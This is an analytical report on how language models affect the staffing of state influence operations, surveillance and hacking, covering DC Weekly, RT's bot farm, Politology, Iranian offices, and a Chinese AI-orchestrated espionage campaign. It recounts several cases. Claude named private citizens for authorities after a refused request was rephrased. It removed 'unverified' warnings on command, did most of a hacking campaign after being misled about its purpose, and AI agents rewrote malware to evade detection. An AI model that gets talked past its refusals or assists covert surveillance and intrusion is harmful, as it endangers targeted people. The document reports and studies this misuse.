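States bought influence operations from private companies well before language models could write. Undercover reporters recorded one such group, Team Jorge, offering disinformation, hacking and blackmail. According to OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, the group claimed to have worked on dozens of presidential elections and charged fees in the millions of dollars. The reporters verified that it could get into political targets' messaging accounts and run campaigns through fake accounts.

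Anthropic gives deniability as one of two reasons why customers hire such firms. In the LKM case, Anthropic could read the prompts and name the agency but could not identify the customers. A government that uses its own staff doesn't have an intermediary between itself and the posts.

The other reason is that some customers cannot or do not want to build an operation themselves. A state that hires a firm gets around the manpower bottleneck, because the firm has already found and trained the people. This is particularly useful for an election, when the state needs a large operation for a few months and, if it hired its own staff, would then have to dismiss people who know its secrets.

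Some governments buy the training instead. The Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026) examines BlackCore, an Israeli influence-for-hire company that ran a training programme for government employees in Angola, which included launching an influence operation under supervision. Angola's government still had to provide the staff, but it did not need experienced officers of its own to teach them.

A firm can also spread the cost of building a platform over several customers. Suppose the platform costs $200,000 to build and each campaign costs $20,000 to run. A state that builds its own platform for one campaign pays $220,000, while ten customers sharing a firm's platform pay $40,000 each, before the firm's profit. A language model can reduce both costs, since it helps write the software as well as the posts.

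This only works if the firm can reuse its tools for customers with different politics, and a model makes that easy. LKM's pipeline could produce either side of an argument, and the spring 2025 service ran at least four campaigns on one framework. Anthropic found a user in Kenya who had Claude write batches of 50 tweets praising a government minister, then used the same template word for word to advertise shops. Staff writers would have to learn each new subject, and some might object to switching sides.

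Hiring a firm has disadvantages for a state, too. Employees whom the state didn't choose or vet learn the secret, and the firm has a reason to exaggerate its results. If a dashboard shows millions of views, the customer can't easily tell how many came from real people, and the firm may have generated the views itself. Language models worsen this problem because they make it easy to produce posts and accounts that a firm can count, while real attention remains hard to get.

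Lower costs should bring in customers who could not afford Team Jorge's prices. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened, because Anthropic does not report what LKM or BBS charged.

### What the commercial cases reveal about states

Uncertainty about who paid LKM and BBS matters a great deal for punishing a sponsor, but much less for the manpower bottleneck. A news site in 20 languages takes the same work whether the customer is a ministry, a mining company or a political party. A state can get the same models as an advertising agency, so if one agency can produce 8,913 articles without a newsroom, an intelligence service can too.

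A state might still need more people than a firm for the same output, because officials may have to approve messages and a security service may want someone to watch the operators, as North Korea's does. But the UAE case suggests that a state's operation can also run through a single user. That user produced a wider range of material than either firm, apparently without a large office to draft it.

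The number of people involved is uncertain in all of these cases. Anthropic removed one account each in the LKM, BBS and UAE cases, but other people may have shared those accounts or worked on the operations without using them. Company filings could put an upper limit on the two firms' staff, though they would miss freelancers. No such filings exist for the UAE operation, where the people most likely to be missing from the count are those the user paid.

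## Propaganda offices in Russia, Iran and China that added AI to their staff

An operation run from one account can rely on a language model from the start, but most states already have propaganda offices with writers, managers and outlets, and have to fit a model into them. Such an office could use AI to cut staff, publish more or do better work. Outsiders can count what an office publishes but rarely see its payroll, so most of the evidence is about output rather than staffing.

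| Organisation | Headcount | Output | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DC Weekly | Unknown | 2.4 times as many articles a day | New wording and different subjects, about as persuasive as before |
| RT's bot farm | Unknown | 968 known accounts, no earlier figure | Detailed profiles, little conversation |
| Sputnik and RT | No cut reported | More per person, in Anthropic's judgement | Copy adapted for audiences in several languages |
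| Radio operation in Bangui | No figure since it adopted AI | Daily, no earlier figure | Text that sounded more local |
| Three Iranian institutions | Dozens of activists still at work | Many plans and manuals, no earlier figure | Material in six languages |
| Chinese contractor | Still a team, size unknown | No earlier figure | Comments in the voices of US residents |
| International Burke Institute | At least two operators | No earlier figure | Better comments, but a clumsy website |

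None of the sources describes an office that dismissed people because a model had taken over their work.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

The best measurement comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and credited its articles to invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Most of its articles were ordinary news, which probably made the site look genuine when it ran a fabricated story, usually about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

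Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used an abrupt change in how the site wrote its articles. Until 20 September 2023 it copied them word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, replacing the source's name with its own but changing little else. From that date the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched other outlets' articles from the same day. One article from the first day of the change carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The researchers downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

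The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it started using AI. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the months before that drop as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They also found a jump in weekly output at the date of the switch.

The totals work out to roughly 65 to 80 articles a day in the busier months before AI and 160 to 190 with it, depending on how far output fell in between. If a person needs an hour to rewrite a news story, 160 a day would take 20 people working eight-hour days. But DC Weekly had probably never employed 20 writers. Copying an article and changing a name might take five minutes, so one person could have handled 80 a day. The model let the site rewrite stories, which it had not done before.

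Leaked text shows that the site also used a model for part of an editor's job, scoring articles from other outlets for importance. The model gave a score of 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency. Wack and colleagues could not tell whether the site chose what to publish by score alone or a person used the scores only as advice.

The study cannot show that AI caused the whole increase. The operators changed their sources at about the same time, from The Gateway Pundit and RT to a mix of Fox News and Russian state media. The earlier slowdown may also mean they were already reorganising. Wack and colleagues did not know what the articles cost to produce, and give no staff numbers.

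### The range of topics

To measure range, Wack and colleagues used software that groups words into topics, 28 in this case, and estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. If *pᵢ* is the share of topic *i*, the article's entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*.

An article about a single topic has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as an article divides more evenly among topics. The average rose 55 percent after the switch, from 0.29 to 0.45, though Wack and colleagues call this almost double. If they used natural logarithms, the increase is equivalent to going from 1.3 equally weighted topics per article to 1.6.

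This is also an odd way to measure a whole site's range, because it describes the mix of subjects within each article. A site that published one article on each of 28 subjects would score zero.

In a second, more informative test, Wack and colleagues had a classifier rate from 0 to 1 how strongly articles from June and October 2023 concerned four subjects. Ratings rose for guns (0.29 to 0.69), crime (0.61 to 0.83) and international news (0.70 to 0.83), and fell for US domestic news (0.57 to 0.39). The wars in Ukraine and Israel did not fully explain the rise in guns and crime. The subjects clearly changed, but Wack and colleagues could not rule out that this was an accident of the new method.

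The model gave the operators more sources to choose from. When they could only copy articles, they needed ones that already had the right slant, but now they could take a story from a mainstream outlet, or one in Russian, and have the model add it. Leaked notes show they asked the model for a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, and for articles that favoured Republicans. An office without AI would have needed writers who could do this convincingly in English.

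### Whether readers noticed a difference

Wack and colleagues then tested whether the additional articles were less convincing. They randomly chose ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from each period. In a survey, 880 American adults rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The site's credibility was almost the same in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.51).

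The site had stolen its older articles from other outlets, so the test compared AI rewriting with the work of professional writers. It shows that the site could disguise its copying without making the articles noticeably less persuasive. It did not compare the model with the operation's own staff. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, came closer to that comparison by testing GPT-3 against articles by foreign propagandists. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and under some conditions they matched the originals after a small amount of work by a fluent English speaker, who improved the instructions or picked the best results.

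### Publishing without a reviewer

After it was exposed, the operation soon set up similar sites. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied CopyCop, a network of such sites that spreads stories for a pro-Russian operation. They collected 2,646 French articles that 84 of its sites published between December 2024 and December 2025.

Nine percent of the articles (238) contained what seemed to be text from a model left in by mistake. One article included a checklist of ten instructions in English for the model, including to rewrite the source in French, remove references to other media, condemn President Macron and President Zelensky, and speak well of Vladimir Putin.

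The true number of mistakes may be somewhat lower. Icard and colleagues used another language model to find them, and one of their examples of stray English is an invitation to receive new posts by email, which many websites display automatically. Excluding all 42 cases of stray English still leaves 196 articles, or 7 percent, with mistakes.

Nobody appears to have read those articles before they went online. Musser's cost model included wages for a person to approve each post, and this propaganda office seems to have saved at least some of that labour. The articles were also poorer journalism than the French newspaper articles Icard and colleagues used for comparison. They contained about a third as many quotations, relative to their length. Nearly 10 percent shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5 percent of the newspaper articles.

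The writing style suggests that the operators used open-weight models from the Llama 3 family, and possibly some from the French company Mistral, so there may have been no AI provider to read their instructions. Outsiders know about the checklist only because there was no reviewer.

### RT's software for running accounts

RT had also started to automate the creation and operation of fake accounts before ChatGPT existed. Its managers wanted new ways to distribute material beyond television. The man who had become its deputy editor-in-chief by early 2022 organised the development of software for this, known as a "bot farm", and others began buying the infrastructure in April 2022. In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X belonging to the bot farm.

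In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, he recruited the employee of RT, the state news network, who had thought of the bot farm and the one who had built it. This gave the FSB a working system and staff who already understood it.

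The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), written with Canadian and Dutch agencies, describes how operators used Meliorator to create and run online personas. An operator chose a type of persona, and the software filled in details such as a location, a biography and political views, then registered the account. The operator could then have one persona or a group post, like, share or comment. Some personas had full profiles and spread material, others were almost blank and only liked it, and a third kind built up followers and repeated other accounts' posts.

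AI had a fairly small role in this operation. It generated profile pictures, but much of the rest was ordinary automation. Several of the posts the Justice Department describes shared videos of Putin, which needed little original writing.

The personas could answer private messages but generally avoided doing so, because this required real-time replies. Supplying identities and pressing buttons no longer took much labour, but conversation still did. The commercial service that Anthropic found in 2025 went further by using Claude to decide when a persona should comment and to write the comment.

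Neither US agency reports how many people ran the bot farm, so the number of personas per operator is unknown. The figure of 968 may also be an inaccurate count of active personas, because X had already suspended many of the accounts. The software worked only on X as of June 2024, although its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram.

### Writing for outlets that already exist

Sputnik and RT did not need a bot farm to reach people, since they had broadcasts, websites and Telegram channels. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users were producing material for Russian state media, and describes three of the users in some detail:

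- A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles for Sputnik's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti.
- A contractor wrote articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik, and for a Telegram channel that presented itself as independent. A Sputnik presenter supervised the work.
- An employee of a state-owned outlet prepared captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts.

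These cases are covert where the users hid the state's role. A state broadcaster that uses AI to write captions is not running a covert operation. The users passed Russian claims through a chain of outlets to make them look independently confirmed, including false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election. In one operation, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present the claims as fact.

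The former editor could presumably translate Romanian without help, so Claude mainly saved time. The contractor may have needed Claude to work in Spanish, but Anthropic does not report how well the contractor knew the language.

Anthropic's judgement that Claude greatly increased each person's output is hard to check, because the company published no earlier figures for comparison and could not tell what share of any outlet's material had passed through Claude. It matched some of Claude's text to published items, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and a script that went on air. All these newsrooms kept their editors, and Anthropic reports no job cuts.

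A Russian operation without an established outlet saved labour differently, by copying articles and using ChatGPT for promotion. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute (IBI), a supposed community of experts in Israel whose ranking of countries by sovereignty flatters Russia. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts and replies promoting the institute on five platforms, but not to write its articles. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

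Copying a scholar's paper takes even less work than generating one, and it provides real research and a real reputation. Stolen work therefore let the IBI publish research without having any researchers. It took one article about migration from an American think tank and credited it to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

Brandt, a former head of the US government's centre on foreign influence, concludes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that AI is speeding up these operations without completely changing them. Brandt argues that AI let the operators promote the institute in several languages without the mistakes that used to expose such campaigns. This fits the posts better than the rest of the operation. The institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", leaving the Russian word for a traffic light untranslated.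 A Telegram channel that claimed to be American offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The operators either did not use a good model for everything or did not have a fluent person check the result.

OpenAI describes two of the operators. One also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel. The other made logos for a dozen channels aimed at five countries and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. This operator may have been unable to read the channels or had to report on them to someone else.

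Some online traces suggest that a handful of real people in Israel also represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the Russians. According to Brandt, Meta found that the operation had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on academic websites. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

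OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. Most posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. It is unclear whether ChatGPT increased the campaign's output, because there is no known period when the campaign ran without it.

### Managing staff and writing plans

Much of the work in a large office is directing staff and reporting on what they did. The clearest example of a model used for management comes from the coordinator in Bangui, who used Anthropic's Claude to score staff and recommend dismissals. When Claude flagged that the scoring gave weight to political views, the coordinator kept the criterion under a neutral name.

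Claude also wrote scripts, posts and statements for spokespeople at the Russian House, a cultural centre in Bangui. It refused to name real people as militants, a label that could have led security forces to act against them, so the coordinator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) identifies the coordinator as Artur Tevosyan, who works for Politology, an influence network controlled by the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Invoices from April and May 2026 show that he paid a little over €20 a month each for ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI told All Eyes on Wagner that the linked accounts were mainly used to translate and summarise press reviews and to do research from public sources.

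Tevosyan had run a translation business in Paris until the end of 2025, so he already had the language skills. The two subscriptions did the work of an assistant and a personnel department, which freed time for his other work. If supervision takes less time, a station could also take on more staff. Anthropic does not report how many employees he scored or whether any lost their jobs.

The radio station also had an audience and a method before it began using Claude. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) recounts that the station accused a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation of spying in May 2024, which set off a wave of similar stories in the region. AI may have made such campaigns quicker to produce, but their reach came from the station.

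Iranian users had the model do even more planning. Anthropic removed three accounts and linked each to a different state propaganda institution: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), a provincial office of Islamic propaganda in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users had Claude write campaign plans, operating manuals, systems for managing personas, and databases of targets. The ICCO user produced a nine-part plan for influence abroad and an organisational plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral.

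Anthropic says this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed programme office, but without AI the institutions might have written a shorter plan, or none. Anthropic also does not show how many of these plans anyone carried out, and any that went unused saved no labour.

The Mashhad office also kept a large human workforce. Its "content factory", Manjanegh (Catapult), had dozens of activists in several provinces who rewrote public reports by Iran's security services and published them under personas with no visible link to those services. The office then paid to promote the material in more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

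Language models are good at rewriting reports, yet activists did that work while the model wrote the plans. Anthropic does not explain why. The activists may have been volunteers, in which case replacing them would save little money, or they may have had accounts and contacts that the office wanted to use. Mobilising them may also have been a goal in itself, because Iran's official doctrine treats propaganda as a religious duty.

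Claude's clearest contribution to quality was language. The three operations worked in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and planned to reach 20 languages. A provincial office would struggle to find activists who could write in all of those. Anthropic rated the operations Category Three, partly because channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards spread the material.

The private Chinese company whose operators posed as US residents used ChatGPT for more routine office work. According to OpenAI, the operators asked ChatGPT to extract usernames from text, remove links, format data for spreadsheets and write code to manage accounts on several platforms. They also had it draft and polish reports on their own work. One report explained how to build lasting personas on Facebook and combine ordinary posts with paid advertising.

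These requests show that each operator spent part of the day on tasks readers never see. A model that shortens those tasks gives operators more time to run personas, even if they write every comment by hand. The company also used ChatGPT for the comments and for comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident.

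The company still had a team, but OpenAI does not give the team's size or how much it produced before adopting AI. OpenAI lists its Category One rating under a second Chinese network, which used only one platform, while the company's operators posted on several.

### A staff list from before the chatbots

Politology, which its members call "the Company", is the only one of these organisations with a detailed staffing record. For *Propaganda Machine*, Peruchon and Layan (2026) worked with other journalists on 1,431 pages of leaked documents from the network. By May 2024 it reportedly had 98 operatives in St Petersburg, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. A group of 34 analysts followed 15 countries, or just over two per country.

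The network's budget from January to October 2024 was about $7.3 million, or roughly $750,000 a month. Payments for publishing articles often exceeded $300,000 a month. A local journalist in the Central African Republic had earned $50 for an article, while the network paid as much as $10,000 for one about Libya. It also set aside nearly $100,000 in May 2024, partly to run the radio station in Bangui.

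Harouna Drabo, a journalist and specialist in information warfare whom All Eyes on Wagner interviewed, says generative AI significantly reduces the cost of the people and logistics such operations need. Politology's 34 analysts are the easiest to replace, because they monitor and summarise the news, which is what Tevosyan used ChatGPT for. After spending $300,000 a month on articles, Politology had $450,000 left, or about $4,600 per operative. At that rate, dismissing all 34 analysts would save around $156,000 a month, a fifth of the budget. The real saving would probably be smaller, since the $4,600 also has to cover travel, offices and the radio station.

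A model would do less to reduce the payments to newspapers and journalists, because Politology was paying for their audience and apparent independence as well as their writing. The leaked records end in 2024 and the invoices for ChatGPT and Claude date from 2026, so it would take a newer staff list to show whether Politology still employs 34 analysts, has moved some to other work, or has given them more countries to follow.

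## Espionage with fewer analysts, linguists and engineers

Many employees of intelligence services spend their day as Politology's analysts do, reading and summarising foreign news. Espionage also needs linguists who can talk to sources, engineers who build surveillance systems and hackers who steal documents. These specialists can't easily do one another's jobs, so a service with hundreds of analysts may still have nobody who speaks the right dialect. How much a language model relieves the manpower bottleneck therefore depends on which kind of specialist the service lacks.

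### Analysts and the religious-affairs desk

The Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs is the best candidate for an office that shrank because of AI, but Anthropic describes it in two different ways. In its summary of trends, Anthropic reports a reduction from many teams to a single office, and Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* both repeat this. In its detailed write-up of the case, Anthropic describes a group of accounts and one operator who probably ran a collection desk, but mentions neither the former teams nor the number of investigations.

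Both descriptions could be true, since the operator might have colleagues, or the "office" might be one person with several accounts. But they support different conclusions about staffing, because an operator who does the work of a team may never have had a team to replace. Anthropic doesn't give an earlier headcount, or a date or source for the reduction. It also doesn't say whether the analysts lost their jobs or were reassigned.

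The operator ran four lines of work at once. Claude read material in several languages and filled in Chinese templates for daily digests and reports on individuals. The templates had fields for each person's activities related to China, any scandals, and a "grab handle", a Communist Party term for something officials can use as leverage. The targets included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

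If the "thousands of investigations per month" in the summary means at least 2,000, the desk produced about 91 every working day. A single operator could have spent five minutes on each. If each investigation would take an analyst a full day, the same output would require about 90 analysts. But if an "investigation" is a short digest entry that takes 20 minutes to write, four analysts could keep up. Anthropic doesn't define the word, so the saving could be anywhere in that range.

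For comparison, a surveillance organisation in Iran with seven departments claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year, or about 530 a month. Its files may have been more thorough, since its case-management system had fields for a person's beliefs and criminal record. The organisation also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, and named 39 opposition accounts as a result. Someone reading one tweet every ten seconds would need 54 eight-hour days to read them all.

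The labor saving looks smaller in other cases. One Chinese operation, which Anthropic thinks was probably run by a government contractor, used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into briefings for officials, a job one or two people could do by hand.

A local Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual on using Claude for its daily briefings. The manual could shorten training, because a new employee could follow it instead of learning the format from an experienced analyst. Anthropic does not report whether anyone else in the bureau used the manual.

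Claude's refusals did not reliably prevent this kind of work. In a related case, it refused to write a weekly report on potential troublemakers for a user with links to a police academy. After the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens for the authorities to control.

### A recruiter who knew no Arabic

The operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria lacked a language the work required. Software separate from Claude had copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into Chinese-language records and looked for people who might be open to recruitment because they had money problems, were separated from their families or had lost faith in their cause. The operator wanted informants with access to Uyghur units that had recently joined the new Syrian army, and offered to pay for reports.

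Claude wrote and translated the messages, rated the candidates and advised the operator during the conversations. It also reviewed the text in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. This was a weaker check than review by a colleague who spoke Arabic natively and might catch a mistake that Claude makes every time. The same model wrote and reviewed the text, and the operator couldn't judge the text or the reviews.

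Another case from 2026 gives some reason to think such conversations can work. People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talk to his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not notice. But those operators instructed Claude in Persian, so they could presumably read what it sent.

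Claude declined several of the recruiter's requests, including those for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale, but it helped with the outreach. Anthropic doesn't report whether the recruiter got the refused work done some other way.

Some people must also have replied, since Claude translated their answers, but Anthropic does not say whether anyone agreed to inform, took money or supplied accurate information. Handling informants still required people. An informant who is paid for reports has a reason to invent them, so somebody has to know enough about Syria to notice. Anthropic suspects that the operator was preparing the results for a case officer, the person who manages informants. The operator also picked out targets with relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, but threatening those relatives would require help from China's domestic security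 services.

### One consultant and a national surveillance platform

In Mali, a single Claude subscriber built a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. Anthropic thinks the subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. This is domestic surveillance, a borderline case of covert operation, but a service that spies abroad needs similar software.

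Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings. It also matches people against the national biometric registry. Malian law requires a court order before anyone can disclose some of these records, but the consultant designed the platform to get around this requirement. An officer can enter any phone number without a warrant, and a language model writes a dossier on it.

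The project saved labour both in building the platform and in running it. Claude did the programming for the consultant who built it. Once the platform was running, another model on the service's own machines wrote the dossiers, which analysts would otherwise have written. Because that model runs privately, Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's use of Claude but left the platform working.

A consultant using a chatbot still needs access to connect a platform to a mobile network, so the state presumably had to arrange cooperation from the phone companies and the agencies that keep its registries. People also have to maintain the equipment and decide what to do with the dossiers. Anthropic does not report how long the work took, how well the platform performs or whether other engineers helped.

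Without Claude, Mali might have bought a system from abroad instead of hiring a team of engineers. Anthropic caught a likely vendor of this kind, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, using Claude to develop a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. If Mali would otherwise have bought a system, Claude saved it money and kept the project secret from a foreign supplier, but may not have reduced the number of engineers its intelligence service needed.

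A provincial Iranian unit in Qom needed programmers more continuously. It used Claude to build and repair several surveillance tools, including a browser extension that posed as a guide to prayer times while collecting users' identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but agreed to much of the programming. In another Iranian case, it refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did less well with smaller tasks that looked harmless on their own. Refusals may therefore do more to prevent automated profiling than to stop such units from overcoming a shortage of engineers, because code for a browser extension can look ordinary whoever requests it.

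### The Chinese hacking campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They misled Claude, Anthropic's model, about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort.

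| Stage | Claude's part | The human operators' part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Named the targets |
| Finding a way in | 1 to 4 hours of searching, testing and breaking in | 2 to 10 minutes to review the findings and approve the attack |
| Moving through the network | Tested stolen passwords and mapped what they opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to sensitive systems |
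| Taking data | 2 to 6 hours of collecting and sorting | 5 to 20 minutes to approve what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote all of them | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

The times come from two examples in the report, in which people account for 3 to 5 percent of the combined time, less than Anthropic's overall estimate of their effort. The overall figure may include preparation, but Anthropic does not explain how it measured effort. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign.

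If people once did all of this work and now do 10 to 20 percent of it, each operator can do the work of five to ten. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave an estimate at the top of that range in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, saying the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people.

Klein also said the hardest part was building the framework, the software that gave Claude its tasks and tracked the results, and called this work "human intensive". Anthropic did not say how many people it took. Suppose five programmers spent six months on it, or 30 person-months. If one operator could then do the work of ten, the group would save nine person-months every month and make up for the 30 person-months in less than four months. A group that planned only one short campaign would do better to hire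 hackers. By 2026, though, anyone could download a framework with many of the same functions.

The group's working hours also suggest it still depended on people. According to CyberScoop, the hackers mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Claude could have worked through the night, so the most likely explanation is that it had to wait for someone to approve the next step. The teams that apparently took over access to the victims' networks needed staff too, and Anthropic's estimate of ten people may not include them.

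### Doubts about the 80 to 90 percent

Several security researchers questioned the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces others could use to check its account, and that the techniques were all available off the shelf. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. But she pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up, which standard tools could have done, or how often people had to intervene.

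Easterly's objection matters most for manpower. Hackers have long used software to scan networks and try passwords. If Claude merely started those programs, Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent figure includes some work that people had stopped doing years earlier.

As evidence that Claude was working without people, Anthropic first reported that it made thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, which is still too fast for someone typing. Claude also invented some results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to spend time checking its results.

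Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could run one privately. She suggested the hackers wanted Washington to notice. If so, the campaign may be a poor guide to how China staffs operations it wants to keep secret. But the group may simply have wanted the best programming model it could get.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared technical indicators privately with companies and research labs, and that it had never called the operation fully automatic. Uren (2025) also defended the report in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*. He argued that the framework was the innovation, so it didn't matter that the hacking tools were ordinary. He also argued that the campaign looked more like a research project than a normal intelligence operation. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team,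 repeated the 80 to 90 percent figure to Congress, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

None of these replies breaks the figure down by task, so it is still the estimate of the one company that could see the logs. The claim that people made only the main decisions is easier to believe, because Anthropic described those decisions in detail and Klein volunteered how much human work went into them.

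Uren also expected China and North Korea to adopt automated hacking sooner than Western agencies, which would use AI more as an aid to their staff. He reasoned that a service seeking trade secrets from any of a hundred companies can tolerate an AI agent that ruins some of the break-ins, while a service spying on one well-guarded leader may get only one chance.

### Russian hackers and Chinese students in 2026

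By 2026, the people in such operations often oversaw the hacking rather than doing it themselves, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic linked one espionage campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It took email from at least eight organisations.

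Claude helped the hacking group choose whom to approach. It also set up the infrastructure, ran commands on victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software recognised the group's malware, agents rewrote it until the software no longer did, a job that had required skilled programmers. Defenders could once create weeks of work for a hacking group by detecting its tools, but automated rewriting shifts some of that burden back to defenders.

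A person still made each targeting decision and refined the automated routines when needed. Some jobs, such as copying victims' cloud files, ran on a schedule with nobody involved. Anthropic refers to "one of the operators", so there was more than one, but it does not say how many there were or how many there had been earlier.

Other companies have seen parts of the same change. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report by the security firm Bitdefender on a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malware. Unit 42, the security firm Palo Alto Networks' research team, found a Chinese-speaking hacker who had a DeepSeek model look for targets and start attacks by itself. The confirmed damage came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand, and Unit 42 did not link the hacker to a state.

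The clearest case of lower skill requirements is a group in the Chinese city of Changsha. At least two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations. Thirteen AI agents collected material such as US military publications on a schedule, and another automated routine found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage but does not name an agency behind it. Such cases make a group's skill a less useful clue to whether a state sponsors it.

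The students had some experience, as one had already interned at a security company. They limited their hands-on work to victims inside China, even though their agents were scouting government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Finding possible ways into foreign networks had become easy for them, but Anthropic does not explain why they left so many of them unused.

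## How many personas one person can run, and what still takes people

The user who ran the influence operation for UAE officials managed about 300 fake influencers through one Claude account. Each employee of the Internet Research Agency was supposed to run sixteen accounts, according to leaked targets. The first number is almost 19 times the second, but that ratio isn't a reliable measure of how much a language model raised an operator's productivity. Other people may have worked on the UAE operation without logging in to Claude, and the agency's staff may have ignored the target their manager set.

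Similar problems affect nearly every case below. Ratios marked "up to" are based on the assumption that one person did all the work, which nobody has established.

| Case | People known | Personas or jobs | Ratio | Sponsor | Breakout Scale | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet Research Agency | One employee | 16 accounts | 10 to 16 | Russia, through a private backer | No rating, but its rallies fit Six | Fair: a leaked target |
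| Chinese police programme | 300 in one province, more elsewhere | Thousands of accounts | About 30 at most | China | Not stated | Fair: internal reports, partly confirmed |
| RT's bot farm | Unknown | 968 accounts | Unknown | Russia | Not stated | Good on accounts, none on staff |
| Network of spring 2025 | Unknown | Over 100 accounts | Up to 100 | Unknown | Not stated | Weak on staff |
| LKM Company | One Claude account | About 320 X accounts | Up to 320 | Unknown customers | Two | Weak on staff |
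| BBS Bilisim | One Claude account | About 1,000 X accounts | Up to 1,000 | Unknown | Two | Weak on staff |
| "Deadshot" | One Claude user | About 300 accounts | Up to 300 | UAE officials | Three | Weak on staff |
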